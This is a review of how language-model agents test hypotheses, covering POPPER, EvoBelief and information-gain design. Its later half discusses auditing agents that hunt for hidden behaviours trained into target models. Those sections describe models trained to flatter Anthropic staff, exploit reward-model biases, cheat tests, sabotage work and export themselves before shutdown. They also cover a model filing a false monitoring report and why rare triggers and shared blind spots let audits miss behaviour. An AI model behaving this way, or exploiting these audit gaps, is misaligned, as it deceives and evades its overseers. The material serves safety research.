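Success doesn't always rise with the I:C ratio, so more negative testing may not fully explain the gains. It is still the simplest explanation, and it would help in the number game, where guesses are often too narrow. In the blicket game, the opposites prompt significantly raised the I:C ratio of non-thinking models but left their average success unchanged. In the number game with listed rules, the same prompt roughly doubled the ratios of the two larger Qwen3 models but hardly changed their success, although that version was easy and left less room for improvement.

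Another possibility is that the models learned to vary their tests. Studies of people have had mixed results on whether variety helps. Branchini and colleagues found more variety in the successful training group, but in Gale and Ball's 2005 experiment, students who found the rule tried almost the same number of different kinds of triple as those who didn't (7.0 and 6.9).

The models may also have learned to pick tests that separate plausible rules. Thinking in opposites can lead to such tests, including positive ones. A player who guesses "going up by two" from 2-4-6 and reverses "even" will test 3-5-7, which fits the guess. If the hidden rule is "even numbers going up by two", the answer is "no" and the player learns that the guess was too broad. A player who had learned only to run negative tests would try triples like 2-4-7 and 6-4-2, get the expected "no" each time, and keep the wrong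 guess.

Adding games in which the first guess is too broad could therefore distinguish these explanations. Bertolazzi and colleagues' word games also lack such cases. Suppose the hidden rule is "increasing, and the last number is a multiple of the first", and the example is 3-7-12. Most players would probably guess "increasing" first, and the positive test 5-6-9 would refute that guess. Researchers could mix these games with ordinary ones and give them to the untrained models, the students of the opposites prompt and students trained on ordinary turns.

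If training taught the opposites students a habit of negative testing, they would run mostly negative tests in both kinds of game and do worse than the untrained models when the guess was too broad. If it taught them only to vary their tests, they would run a similar mixture in both. If it taught them to choose informative tests, they would run more positive tests when the guess was too broad and more negative ones when it was too narrow. Giving the students' tests and answers to an untrained model would show how much of the improvement came from the tests and how much came from the students interpreting the answers better.

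### Rewarding informative tests

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for the expected information gain of each test it proposes, without favouring either kind of test. To calculate the gain, the training program works out what each hypothesis on a finite list predicts. With the three rules from the earlier 2-4-6 example, the model would receive a reward of one bit for proposing 2-4-8 and nothing for 8-10-12 or 7-5-1.

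Averaging over all the hypotheses and possible answers gives a test the same reward whichever hypothesis is true. If the program instead rewarded the information that a test happened to produce, luck would affect the reward. The method can also credit a test for the information that later tests yield, up to a fixed number of steps ahead, with less weight on more distant tests. This matters when a test reveals little by itself but makes a much better test possible.

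The reward is exact only for the hypotheses on the program's list, which may leave out some that matter. A model trained on lists of narrow rules could earn the full reward for separating them without learning to test for a broader rule that covers them all.

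## Procedures that fix in advance what would count against a hypothesis

Prompts and training can improve a model's tests, but the model still chooses which tests to run. A program around the model can take over some decisions by requiring a prediction before each experiment, working out how the result bears on the hypothesis, and accepting the hypothesis only once the evidence reaches a set level.

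### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that runs a series of statistical tests on existing datasets to decide whether to call a hypothesis validated. In one run, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use as a signal. The null hypothesis was that it doesn't.

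First, a model derives a measurable implication, for example that ZAP70 activity rises and falls with the activity of other interleukin-2 genes across tissues. The model gets column names and a few example rows but not the full data, so it can't easily pick a test with a known result. A second model then scores the test's relevance, and the program discards tests that score too low. The ZAP70 test is relevant if there must be no correlation whenever the main null hypothesis is true.

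Next, an agent writes the code for the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no correlation. The program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted rate of false validations, POPPER marks the hypothesis as validated. Otherwise the first model designs another test, up to a limit of three or five tests.

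### Why the program can multiply e-values

An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds or worse. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, so a large payout is evidence against the hypothesis. Multiplying e-values is like staking the whole payout from each bet on the next one.

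Multiplying the e-values is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, each one still averages at most 1 given the data from all earlier tests. If the product so far is 8, for example, the expected product after the next test is then at most 8. The expected product therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, no matter when the agent decides to stop. Because the product is never negative, it can reach 20 at most one time in 20. Otherwise those cases alone would push its average above 1.

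With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If three tests give e-values of 2, 4 and 3, the running product is 2, then 8, then 24, so POPPER validates the hypothesis after the third test, even though no single e-value reaches 20.

POPPER's conversion formula is e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published figures fit κ = 0.5, which gives e = 1/(2√p). The e-values 2, 4 and 3 then correspond to p-values of about 0.063, 0.016 and 0.028. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to pass. This is strict, but running up to five independent tests and stopping when one has a p-value below 0.05 would validate a false hypothesis 23% of the time.

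Reusing data can break the condition for multiplying e-values. If an agent runs the same test twice on the same data and gets an e-value of 5 each time, the product is 25, but the second test adds no evidence. POPPER's prompt prohibits redundant tests, but two different analyses of one dataset can still rely on much of the same evidence.

In the ZAP70 run, the first test had a p-value of 1, which lowered the product to 0.5. The second, a correlation test, had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third test gave no result, and a test of rare gene variants then brought the product to 30.78, above the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1. The reported p-values alone would give a product of about 61, so the program apparently treated the missing result as another p-value of 1.

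### Error rates and power

Huang and colleagues measured how often POPPER validated false hypotheses and how often it validated true ones (its power). They tested it on two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate immune proteins and on DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from published research. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the datasets. The table gives the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and α = 0.1.

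| Method | False validated, DiscoveryBench | False validated, interleukin-2 | True validated, DiscoveryBench | True validated, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary ReAct agent | 7.8% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

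POPPER kept false validations close to the 10% limit and found far more true hypotheses than the ordinary agent. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, assumes independent tests and doesn't allow for stopping early. It validated far too many false hypotheses. In the interleukin-2 tasks, POPPER without the relevance check did too. Nine computational biologists had error rates and power similar to POPPER's and took about ten times as long, but together they covered only 18 tasks.

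### Whether POPPER can refute a hypothesis

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis. Its tests are positive tests of the main hypothesis, which predicts a link in the data, and finding the link counts in its favour. A test that finds nothing reduces the product by half at most, and POPPER has no lower threshold at which it would declare the main hypothesis refuted.

If POPPER reaches its test limit without passing the threshold, its prompt requires the verdict "False". This verdict covers hypotheses with too little evidence as well as those the data contradict. On DiscoveryBench, POPPER missed 36% of the true hypotheses. If half the hypotheses it received were true, about 29% of those it called false would be true.

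A successful test also shows only that some link exists. T cells, a kind of immune cell, have high ZAP70 activity and also produce interleukin-2. The correlation across tissues could arise because some tissues contain more T cells, even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. In that case the main null hypothesis would be true and "no correlation" would be false, so the test would fail the relevance condition. The error rates don't measure how often this happens, because shuffling the data removes links produced by a common cause along with all the others.

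POPPER mainly accumulates support for a hypothesis while limiting how often chance alone could produce that support. This is a safeguard because a false hypothesis with no link in the data will usually fail. But Huang and colleagues warn that a low error rate doesn't mean that most validated hypotheses are true. Suppose a model generates 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. At the DiscoveryBench rates, POPPER would validate about 32 true ones and 98 false ones. They suggest dividing α by the number of hypotheses as one possible remedy, but this would reduce the power to detect true hypotheses.

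### EvoBelief and inconclusive results

POPPER evaluates a fixed hypothesis, whereas the agent in *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects rules about its surroundings and revises them as it works. Each rule links an action and a condition to an expected effect. The agent predicts the outcome before it acts, and a wrong prediction can lead it to form new hypotheses. In the paper's example, a compound decomposes when the agent heats it to 100 °C, and the cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel.

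The program allows an experiment only if at least two plausible outcomes would lead the agent to do different things next. The agent must also be able to run the experiment, and its question must be one that no established rule already answers. Before the experiment runs, the program fixes which results would support each rival hypothesis and which would refute it. If all the rivals predict the same outcome, as they would for a test like 8-10-12 in Wason's game, the result doesn't count as support for any of them.

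A result can also be inconclusive, counting neither for nor against a hypothesis, when the required condition never held or the agent couldn't observe the outcome clearly. In a task about which soil nutrients make seeds grow, an early version of EvoBelief threw out a correct rule because nothing had grown, even though growth also required a seed in the soil. That version completed none of six tasks. The revised version counts a lack of growth against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. It completed 19 of 24 new tasks, although Wang and colleagues had fixed two other faults at the same time.

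A rule normally needs support from at least two objects in at least two episodes before it can guide later decisions, so the event that suggested it isn't enough on its own. Counterexamples can narrow, suspend or retire a rule.

### What EvoBelief's gains depend on

In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, EvoBelief had a higher success rate than the same system without learned rules, at 66% versus 43% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% versus 45% with GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 also had a memory of earlier episodes, EvoBelief scored 77% and a rival learning system scored 72%, a difference that could be chance. EvoBelief ran no experiments in ALFWorld, so it made these gains by learning from the results of ordinary actions.

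The best evidence about experiments comes from MiniGrid, a puzzle in which the agent must find which of three keys opens a door and then lift a box in the next room. The working key changes without warning halfway through. The puzzles in the table below also require unexpected steps, such as closing the door before lifting the box. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Variant | Episodes solved | Full system, same puzzles |
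|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 0.4% | 79.2% |
| No learned rules in planning | 0.4% | 79.2% |
| Rules learned but never used | 57.1% | 69.6% |
| Rules usable after one supporting result | 68.3% | 69.6% |

Experiments were essential, partly because they made the agent try actions it would otherwise have avoided. An agent that experimented but never used the resulting rules still solved 57% of the puzzles, sometimes because the experiments had already opened the door and brought the agent close to the box. Requiring repeated support made almost no difference, as expected in a game where the same action always has the same effect. No variant removed the requirement to set criteria in advance, so the study doesn't show how much that requirement contributes.

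In another task, Reactor Lab, the agent must find the law that relates a property of a crystal to the frequency that activates a reactor. EvoBelief fits rival laws to its measurements, and the surviving law must then predict the frequency for a crystal the agent hasn't tried. One law predicted 1,966 Hz, and the reactor activated at that frequency. EvoBelief completed 17 of 24 tasks, while three other agents completed none. EvoBelief validated no law in any of the five tasks where random background radiation obscured the measurements. Its program also fits the laws, and the other agents had no such tool, so its lead doesn't come only from stricter testing.

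### Choosing experiments by expected information gain

EvoBelief decides whether an experiment is worth running but doesn't calculate how informative it will be. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2024) had a program choose each experiment by its expected information gain over hypotheses written by a language model. Their game has a hidden rule about scenes made of coloured blocks. The player sees one scene that fits the rule, tests seven more, and then judges eight new scenes, half of which fit.

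GPT-4 Turbo writes possible rules in English, and another model turns them into code. A separate program weights each rule by how well it fits the results, with a mild preference for short rules, and prompts the model to rewrite the worst ones. The model then proposes scenes that would support or contradict each rule, and the program tests the scene with the highest expected information gain about the current rules.

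This method scored 6.55 out of 8, compared with 4 expected from guessing and an average of 5.26 for people. When the model was given the same rules but chose the scenes itself, the score fell to 4.72, below the 5.84 for random scenes. The improvement came from calculating which scene would best separate the rules, since the program also scored 6.55 when it picked from ten randomly generated scenes instead of the model's proposals.

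The calculation covers only the rules in the current pool. Suppose the hidden rule in Wason's game is "increasing", but the pool contains only "going up by two" and "all even", with equal probability. Testing 1-3-5 yields one bit of information because the two rules give different answers for it. The answer is "yes", which eliminates "all even". The program then assigns "going up by two" a probability of 1 and calculates that no further test would be informative. Testing 2-4-8 would refute the remaining rule, but the program scores it no higher than any other test. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compare their method to research that works within an existing set of ideas and doesn't replace it.

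Later systems differ in how they obtain and compare hypotheses. *BED-LLM* (2025) has the language model propose candidate tests and estimates their information gain from the model's own probabilities. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) has a small model produce many hypotheses and a larger one turn them into a leading explanation and several alternatives. It then runs experiments for which these explanations predict different results. This makes the system less likely to settle on its first idea, but an explanation missing from the set still has no effect on the choice of experiments.

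Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested ten models on a problem where the true mechanism of a chemical reaction was always one of 20 on a list. The model chose the starting concentrations for five experiments, and after each one a program reported how well every mechanism fitted the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and beat a design that spread the experiments out. A program that approximated expected information gain did better still, but unlike the models, it could simulate each mechanism before choosing.

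The weaker models usually identified the plausible mechanisms and how they differed, but then designed a poor experiment. To test whether a catalyst's activation was reversible, one model proposed adding some of the reaction's product, which had little to do with the question. In a stronger trace, the model proposed depriving the reaction of its starting material, because one mechanism would then stall while two others would continue.

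### Testing an explanation on new images

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that looks for the features an image-recognition model depends on. For instance, a model meant to detect vases may actually respond to the flowers in them. SAIA generates and edits images, observes the model's scores and reaches a conclusion, which it must then test on new images.

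For this check, a separate copy of the language model describes two sets of images. Both sets contain the object, but only one has the feature named in SAIA's hypothesis. An image generator produces the pictures, and the program compares the two sets' average scores. If the averages aren't far enough apart, SAIA investigates again, for up to ten rounds. In one case, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears in educational settings. The new images suggested that the model was instead responding to a child playing with the bear.

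Images with the feature are positive tests and images without it are negative tests, so the procedure requires both kinds. It still catches some errors much better than others. Li and colleagues built five models that needed two features together, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach, and five that needed only one of the two. SAIA found both features in four of the five models that needed them together, but in only one of the five that needed just one. An otherwise similar agent without the check never found both.

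The difference follows from how the hypothesis set H relates to the target set T. If a model gives high scores only to wooden benches on beaches, the hypothesis "wooden benches" is too broad, and most new wooden benches will get low scores. If either wood or a beach is enough for a high score, the hypothesis is too narrow. Only a non-wooden bench on a beach would then refute it, and a random set of non-wooden benches may include few or none on beaches. The average scores for wooden and non-wooden benches then stay far apart, and SAIA stops. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that the agent probably stops once it has found one feature.

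SAIA's advantage on simpler models was smaller. For models that depended strongly on a feature, a language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three other methods and rated SAIA's closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time. SAIA also did worse on models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded only when men wore the apron. Li and colleagues think this may reflect confirmation bias, because the expectations of SAIA's language model limit which hypotheses it considers.

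### Which decisions to leave to the model

Few research agents seem to have checks like these. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*. They write that agents usually confirm that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely check whether the comparison was fair, whether the sample was large enough, or how many other analyses they tried first. This is their judgment from reading the literature, since experimental design wasn't one of the features they recorded for each system. They call POPPER the clearest attempt to replace a model's opinion of a hypothesis with a test of it.

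Ríos-García and colleagues found that scaffolds explain little of agents' success, but both scaffolds they compared left every scientific decision to the model, so their finding doesn't seem to count against building such procedures. In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' game, the score rose by almost two points out of eight when a program took over choosing the experiments, with the same model and rules.

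Telling a model to follow a procedure is much less effective than having a program carry it out. Kuroki and colleagues prompted nine models to update their beliefs, identify how the hypotheses differ, design an experiment that separates them, and predict its results. All nine then wrote more specific predictions on average, but their accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) similarly reports that models with better-calibrated beliefs chose better experiments only when the procedure explicitly calculated expected information gain and picked the experiment with the highest value.

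Such a procedure can still fail at the steps it leaves to the model. When Huang and colleagues ran POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku, it validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses, although the threshold should have limited this to 10%. The program multiplied the e-values as before. The guarantee assumes that the tests are relevant and the p-values are valid, and at least one of those assumptions must have failed with the weaker model.

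## Investigator agents that audit other models

In an automated audit, an investigator agent experiments on another AI model. It guesses that the target model has some hidden behaviour, sends that model messages to test the guess, and reports what it finds. The hypothesis set H contains the messages that the auditor expects to trigger the behaviour, and the target set T contains the messages that do trigger it. In a real audit nobody knows T, so a missed behaviour looks the same as an absent one. Researchers therefore evaluate auditors with auditing games, in which they train a behaviour into the target model and check whether the auditor finds it.

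### A model that praises only Anthropic researchers

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 target models for auditing games, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Models with the "Contextual Optimism" behaviour give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally.

Suppose an auditor writes a badly flawed research summary and sends it to one of these models several times, posing as a different user each time. The table shows what three hypotheses predict and what the model should do if its training worked.

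| User | "Praises everyone" | "Praises Anthropic's interpretability team" | "Praises all Anthropic researchers" | Actual feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | praise | normal | normal | normal |
| Member of Anthropic's interpretability team | praise | praise | praise | praise |
| Anthropic researcher on another team | praise | normal | praise | praise |
| Researcher at another AI company | praise | normal | normal | normal |

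Suppose an auditor is testing whether a model praises everyone, all Anthropic researchers, or only Anthropic's interpretability team. "Everyone" is too broad, and a positive test refutes it, because the model criticises a student whom the hypothesis predicts it will praise. "Only the interpretability team" is too narrow. Every member of that team will get praise, so the auditor has to write as someone outside it, and the model's praise for an Anthropic researcher on another team refutes the hypothesis. Repeatedly writing as a member of the interpretability team can't separate the three hypotheses, because they all predict praise. The auditor should also write as a researcher at another company, because "all Anthropic researchers" might be too narrow as well, and the model could favour anyone who works on AI.

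The investigator agent in AuditBench rarely discovered through ordinary chat that the target favoured users from Anthropic, since it had no particular reason to claim that it worked there. It did much better with a tool that makes the target write the user's messages instead of the replies. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the target then produced lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The agent needed this output to come up with the right hypothesis, which it could then test by comparing how the model treated users from different AI companies. With the tool, it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

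### Searching for rare behaviour

If 1% of prompts trigger a behaviour, an auditor who sends 100 random prompts has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing it. The auditor would need to send about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some of the AuditBench behaviours are much rarer than that. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) had a model label the targets' replies to ordinary chat prompts. Flattery appeared in over 80% of the flattering model's replies, but Contextual Optimism appeared in about 0.01% of the replies from the model trained to show it. At that rate, an auditor who sends 100 random prompts would miss the behaviour 99% of the time, and would need to send about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

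Positive tests make the search manageable. An auditor who suspects that Anthropic staff get special treatment can claim to be on the staff in every message and, if the guess is right, will probably see the behaviour within a few tries. Most such guesses will be wrong, but the auditor can usually rule them out quickly. At ten messages per guess, 500 messages are enough to check 50 suspected triggers. This applies Klayman and Ha's argument about rare properties to prompts.

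Successful positive tests show that the behaviour exists, but not where it stops. Unsuccessful ones are evidence only against the triggers the auditor thought of. Random prompts give a little information about other triggers. After n random prompts without the behaviour, the auditor can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n, so 100 replies without it are still compatible with a rate of nearly 3%. If a model answers ten million messages a day, something it does 0.01% of the time happens a thousand times a day. The 3/n bound also holds only if the random prompts resemble the ones the model will get in use.

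A clean result can also mean that the behaviour was never tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits with Petri, an open-source tool that turns short instructions into long conversations with a target model. One scenario gave models a chance to export themselves before a shutdown. Several models scored zero, which looks like good behaviour, but they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would cut their work short and never considered the export. Under EvoBelief's rules, such a result would be inconclusive because the condition for the behaviour never held.

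### Fixation and pooled runs

In July 2025, Anthropic published *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, which describes three agents for different parts of an audit. One was an investigator with tools for chatting with the target, searching its training data and inspecting its internal activity.

Its main test was a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, which grades answers during training. The target learned this objective in training, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research. The training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. To win, an auditor has to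 find the objective behind these quirks, not just the quirks.

The investigator won 13% of games under realistic conditions. By comparison, three of four human teams had found the hidden objective. Anthropic reports that the investigator struggled with fixating on early hypotheses.

An auditor could get stuck on a guess that is correct but too narrow. In one published run, the agent guessed that the target model recommended bottled water too often, checked, and wrote "BINGO!". The quirk was real, but the guess was far too narrow a description of what was wrong with the model, and more questions about water would have kept confirming it. SAIA, the agent that audits image-recognition models, probably stopped early for a similar reason after it found one feature.

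When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Pooling probably helps because a run that fixates on water does less harm if another starts with something else. It probably also helps because one agent sees quirks from separate runs together, which can suggest a common cause for quirks that seem unrelated, such as adding chocolate to recipes and being reluctant to send people to doctors.

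The gain is still smaller than independent runs could have given. If one success were enough, four independent runs with a 13% win rate each would win 1 − 0.87^4 of the time, or 43%, and more runs would win more often. Either the parallel runs tended to fail together or some right answers were lost when the results were pooled. Besides fixating, the agents sometimes lost track of their own work during long investigations. Anthropic had used this same game while developing the agents, so both win rates may be somewhat inflated.

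### Success rates in AuditBench

AuditBench covers 14 behaviours, so it gives a broader picture than a game with one target. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model in four ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, followed by one of two methods to stop the model disclosing it when asked.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote about 25,000 tokens during each investigation and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a judging model found the hidden behaviour among the ten. Each target got 16 runs with each set of tools, including these:

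| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Target continues raw text, with an assistant model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes user messages, with an assistant model | 53.2% |
| Auditor supplies the start of the reply, with an assistant model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

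The assistant model, which writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and returns the results, seems to matter more than the technique. When the investigator had to do this itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In some runs the investigator could have the target continue raw text, but in two-thirds of those runs the investigator never tried it.

The tools' advantage also depended on the target model. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

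### What Petri's summaries did to the investigators

Petri's summaries did not give agents the head start they should have. The researchers ran Petri on each target with 106 different instructions and kept the 50 conversations that looked most concerning or bizarre. Agents that read the summaries then probed the target about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. In half of these runs, the agents used their probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as that the model was trying to preserve itself, which the other agents almost never considered.

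The effect varied by behaviour. Agents with ordinary chat found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but agents with the summaries found it in only 37. For the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, the summaries raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41.

This may partly be confirmation bias, since the agents let someone else's hypotheses decide what they tested. But Petri's instructions were mostly about opportunities for sabotage, which don't match the 14 behaviours well, so the hypotheses were often poor to begin with. The agents also did less testing of any kind. To separate these effects, researchers could give agents the summaries and still require the usual number of probes. If their success rate recovered, they had mainly stopped testing too soon.

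### Finding the right hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues think it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one from a huge number of possibilities. One of their target models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour. The agents responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't probe for this kind of cheating.

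If this view is right, better testing can achieve only a limited amount, because changing the mix of positive and negative tests won't help an auditor whose hypotheses never include the cheating. The gains from the assistant model fit this view, since a wide range of prompts can reveal a behaviour that nobody had guessed.

The two skills overlap, however. Another target gets steadily more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. A long conversation in which the user expresses no opinions and wants no praise would help separate the two explanations. An agent that looked for such a test might have noticed its mistake, but it would first have needed to consider another explanation.

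In a newer audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with the invented Oxford study in its training text. In some runs, it could use a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes this method as training Claude to explain its own activations, the numbers inside the network. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the tool to the reply, and read a reference to "known reward model biases". The tool didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found, but it helped them connect a quirk to its cause. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) puts the win rate at only 12% to 15%, though that is four to five times the rate of the baselines. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 13%, because the auditor and scaffold differ from those used in 2025.

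In the same experiment, some agents could search only the text from the target's first stage of training, which included the Oxford documents, while others could also search the data from its later stages. The agents with more data did worse. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, they seemed to expect the problem to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. That expectation was reasonable, since later training does shape how a model behaves, but a single search of the earlier text would have corrected it. Agents without the later data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

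### False findings

AuditBench counts a run as a success if one of ten guesses is right, so the wrong guesses don't lower the score. In a real audit, each wrong guess wastes somebody's time or leads people to blame a model for something it doesn't do.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models report false patterns when used to study another model's behaviour. They tested several methods, including an investigator agent modelled on the one in AuditBench. In one task, the agents had to find the circumstances in which an image generator draws too many cats of a particular colour. The researchers then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that, for every method, at least 40% of the patterns were false.

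The agents had judged patterns by looking at examples, which easily leads to mistakes. Suppose a generator makes 20% of its cats orange whatever the setting, and an agent looks at five pictures in each of 20 settings. There is about a 70% chance that at least one setting will produce three or more orange cats. If an agent then reports "orange cats in kitchens", it did see the orange cats, but kitchens don't make them more likely. Generating five new kitchen pictures, which is a positive test, would usually expose the mistake.

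Madras and colleagues had the methods use half their queries to find patterns and the other half to test them. A program converted the test results into e-values, the measure of evidence that POPPER uses, and applied a rule to decide which patterns to report. If an agent may test up to ten patterns and 10% of its reports may be false on average, the basic version of the rule lets it report a single pattern only if the e-value reaches 100, but five patterns if each reaches 20. This procedure reduced the share of false findings to around the 10% target but also lost about 36% of the true ones, partly because fewer queries were left for the search. Another method, DISCO, recovered more true patterns under the same limit by adjusting the standard to the number of patterns tested.

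### Comparing the target with other models

Retesting can show that a pattern is real, but not that it is unique to the target model. To show that, the auditor also needs to run the same probes on a control model without the hidden behaviour. Prasanna and colleagues trained a student model on the replies of a teacher with no hidden behaviour, then pressed the student to name its secret goal. Two of the hidden behaviours they studied were seeking users' emotional attachment and self-promotion, and up to 16.5% of the student's answers matched each. Students of teachers that had these behaviours named them at least 97% of the time. A single answer in which a model says it wants to maximise engagement is therefore weak evidence of a hidden goal, since an ordinary model sometimes gives the same answer.

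Controls can also show that a model has little of the behaviour investigators are looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with the untrained Qwen3-14B, using prompts meant to trigger each behaviour. Only seven models showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts and clearly more often than the control did. The success rates above come from larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more than an untrained Llama did, though to varying degrees.

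In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and included two benign versions in the audit as controls. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who reviews Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly. The researcher put the chance that a model would try to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

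The benign models made this harder, because they also behaved worse than Claude models that Anthropic has released. One of them gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. An auditor who took any bad behaviour as a sign of sabotage would have flagged that model. The researcher looked for more examples and couldn't establish any. But with only two benign models as controls, an auditor who wrongly flags three benign models in ten would still clear both about half the time. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they did.

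The automated part of the audit caught only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report on the other two models omitted it, and their average scores looked like those of the benign models. The researcher found the evidence against those two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The agent had therefore exposed the sabotage and recognized it, but left it out when combining thousands of conversations into one conclusion.

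### Whether an agent's experiments add anything

An agent that reaches the right answer after a series of experiments may not have reached it because of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a model that ran no experiments of its own. The task was to explain what particular components inside a language model do. In one case, the language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and some components help it choose "Mary".

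The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, wrote three to five hypotheses in each round and designed experiments to test them. It used about 14 tool calls per component. The other system gave the same model a fixed set of results, including some from randomly chosen experiments, and had it produce an explanation in a single pass. Across six tasks, the two systems' explanations matched those of human experts about equally often.

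The agent's experiments were often sensible. For example, it tried sentences about companies instead of people to see whether a component responded to grammar or to the idea of giving. But on this measure, the agent did no better when it chose its own experiments than when it received a standard set. One reason may be that there were few plausible explanations to distinguish between. Another is that Claude already knew some of them. When the researchers asked it about the "Mary and John" task without showing it any results, it recalled the published findings, including the positions of individual components.

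They then mixed random noise into the experimental results for that task. Both systems got much worse when the noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so the systems weren't working from memory alone. Below that level, performance barely changed. The systems may have been good at reading noisy data, or they may have filled the gaps from memory.

The experts' explanations weren't fully reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 new texts it attended most to that word only 42% of the time. An agent that ran this check and rejected the description would lose points for disagreeing with the experts. Haklay and colleagues also point out that scoring only the final explanation gives no credit for a better investigation.

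### Errors that reviewers don't catch

AI companies increasingly use agents like these to help decide whether the next model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

Researchers can't let a possibly dangerous model do serious harm to find out whether it would, so they rely on indirect evidence such as audits that use constructed scenarios. Somebody then has to judge how well that evidence predicts the model's behaviour in use, and people often misjudge this. If training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect. In many fields later experiments would expose these errors, but here they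 could go undiscovered until after a company had released a dangerous model.

Combining evidence from several studies can lead to a wrong conclusion even if each study is sound. Suppose ten audits each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the behaviour lies in a blind spot they all share, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be common among agents with the same weights and training data.

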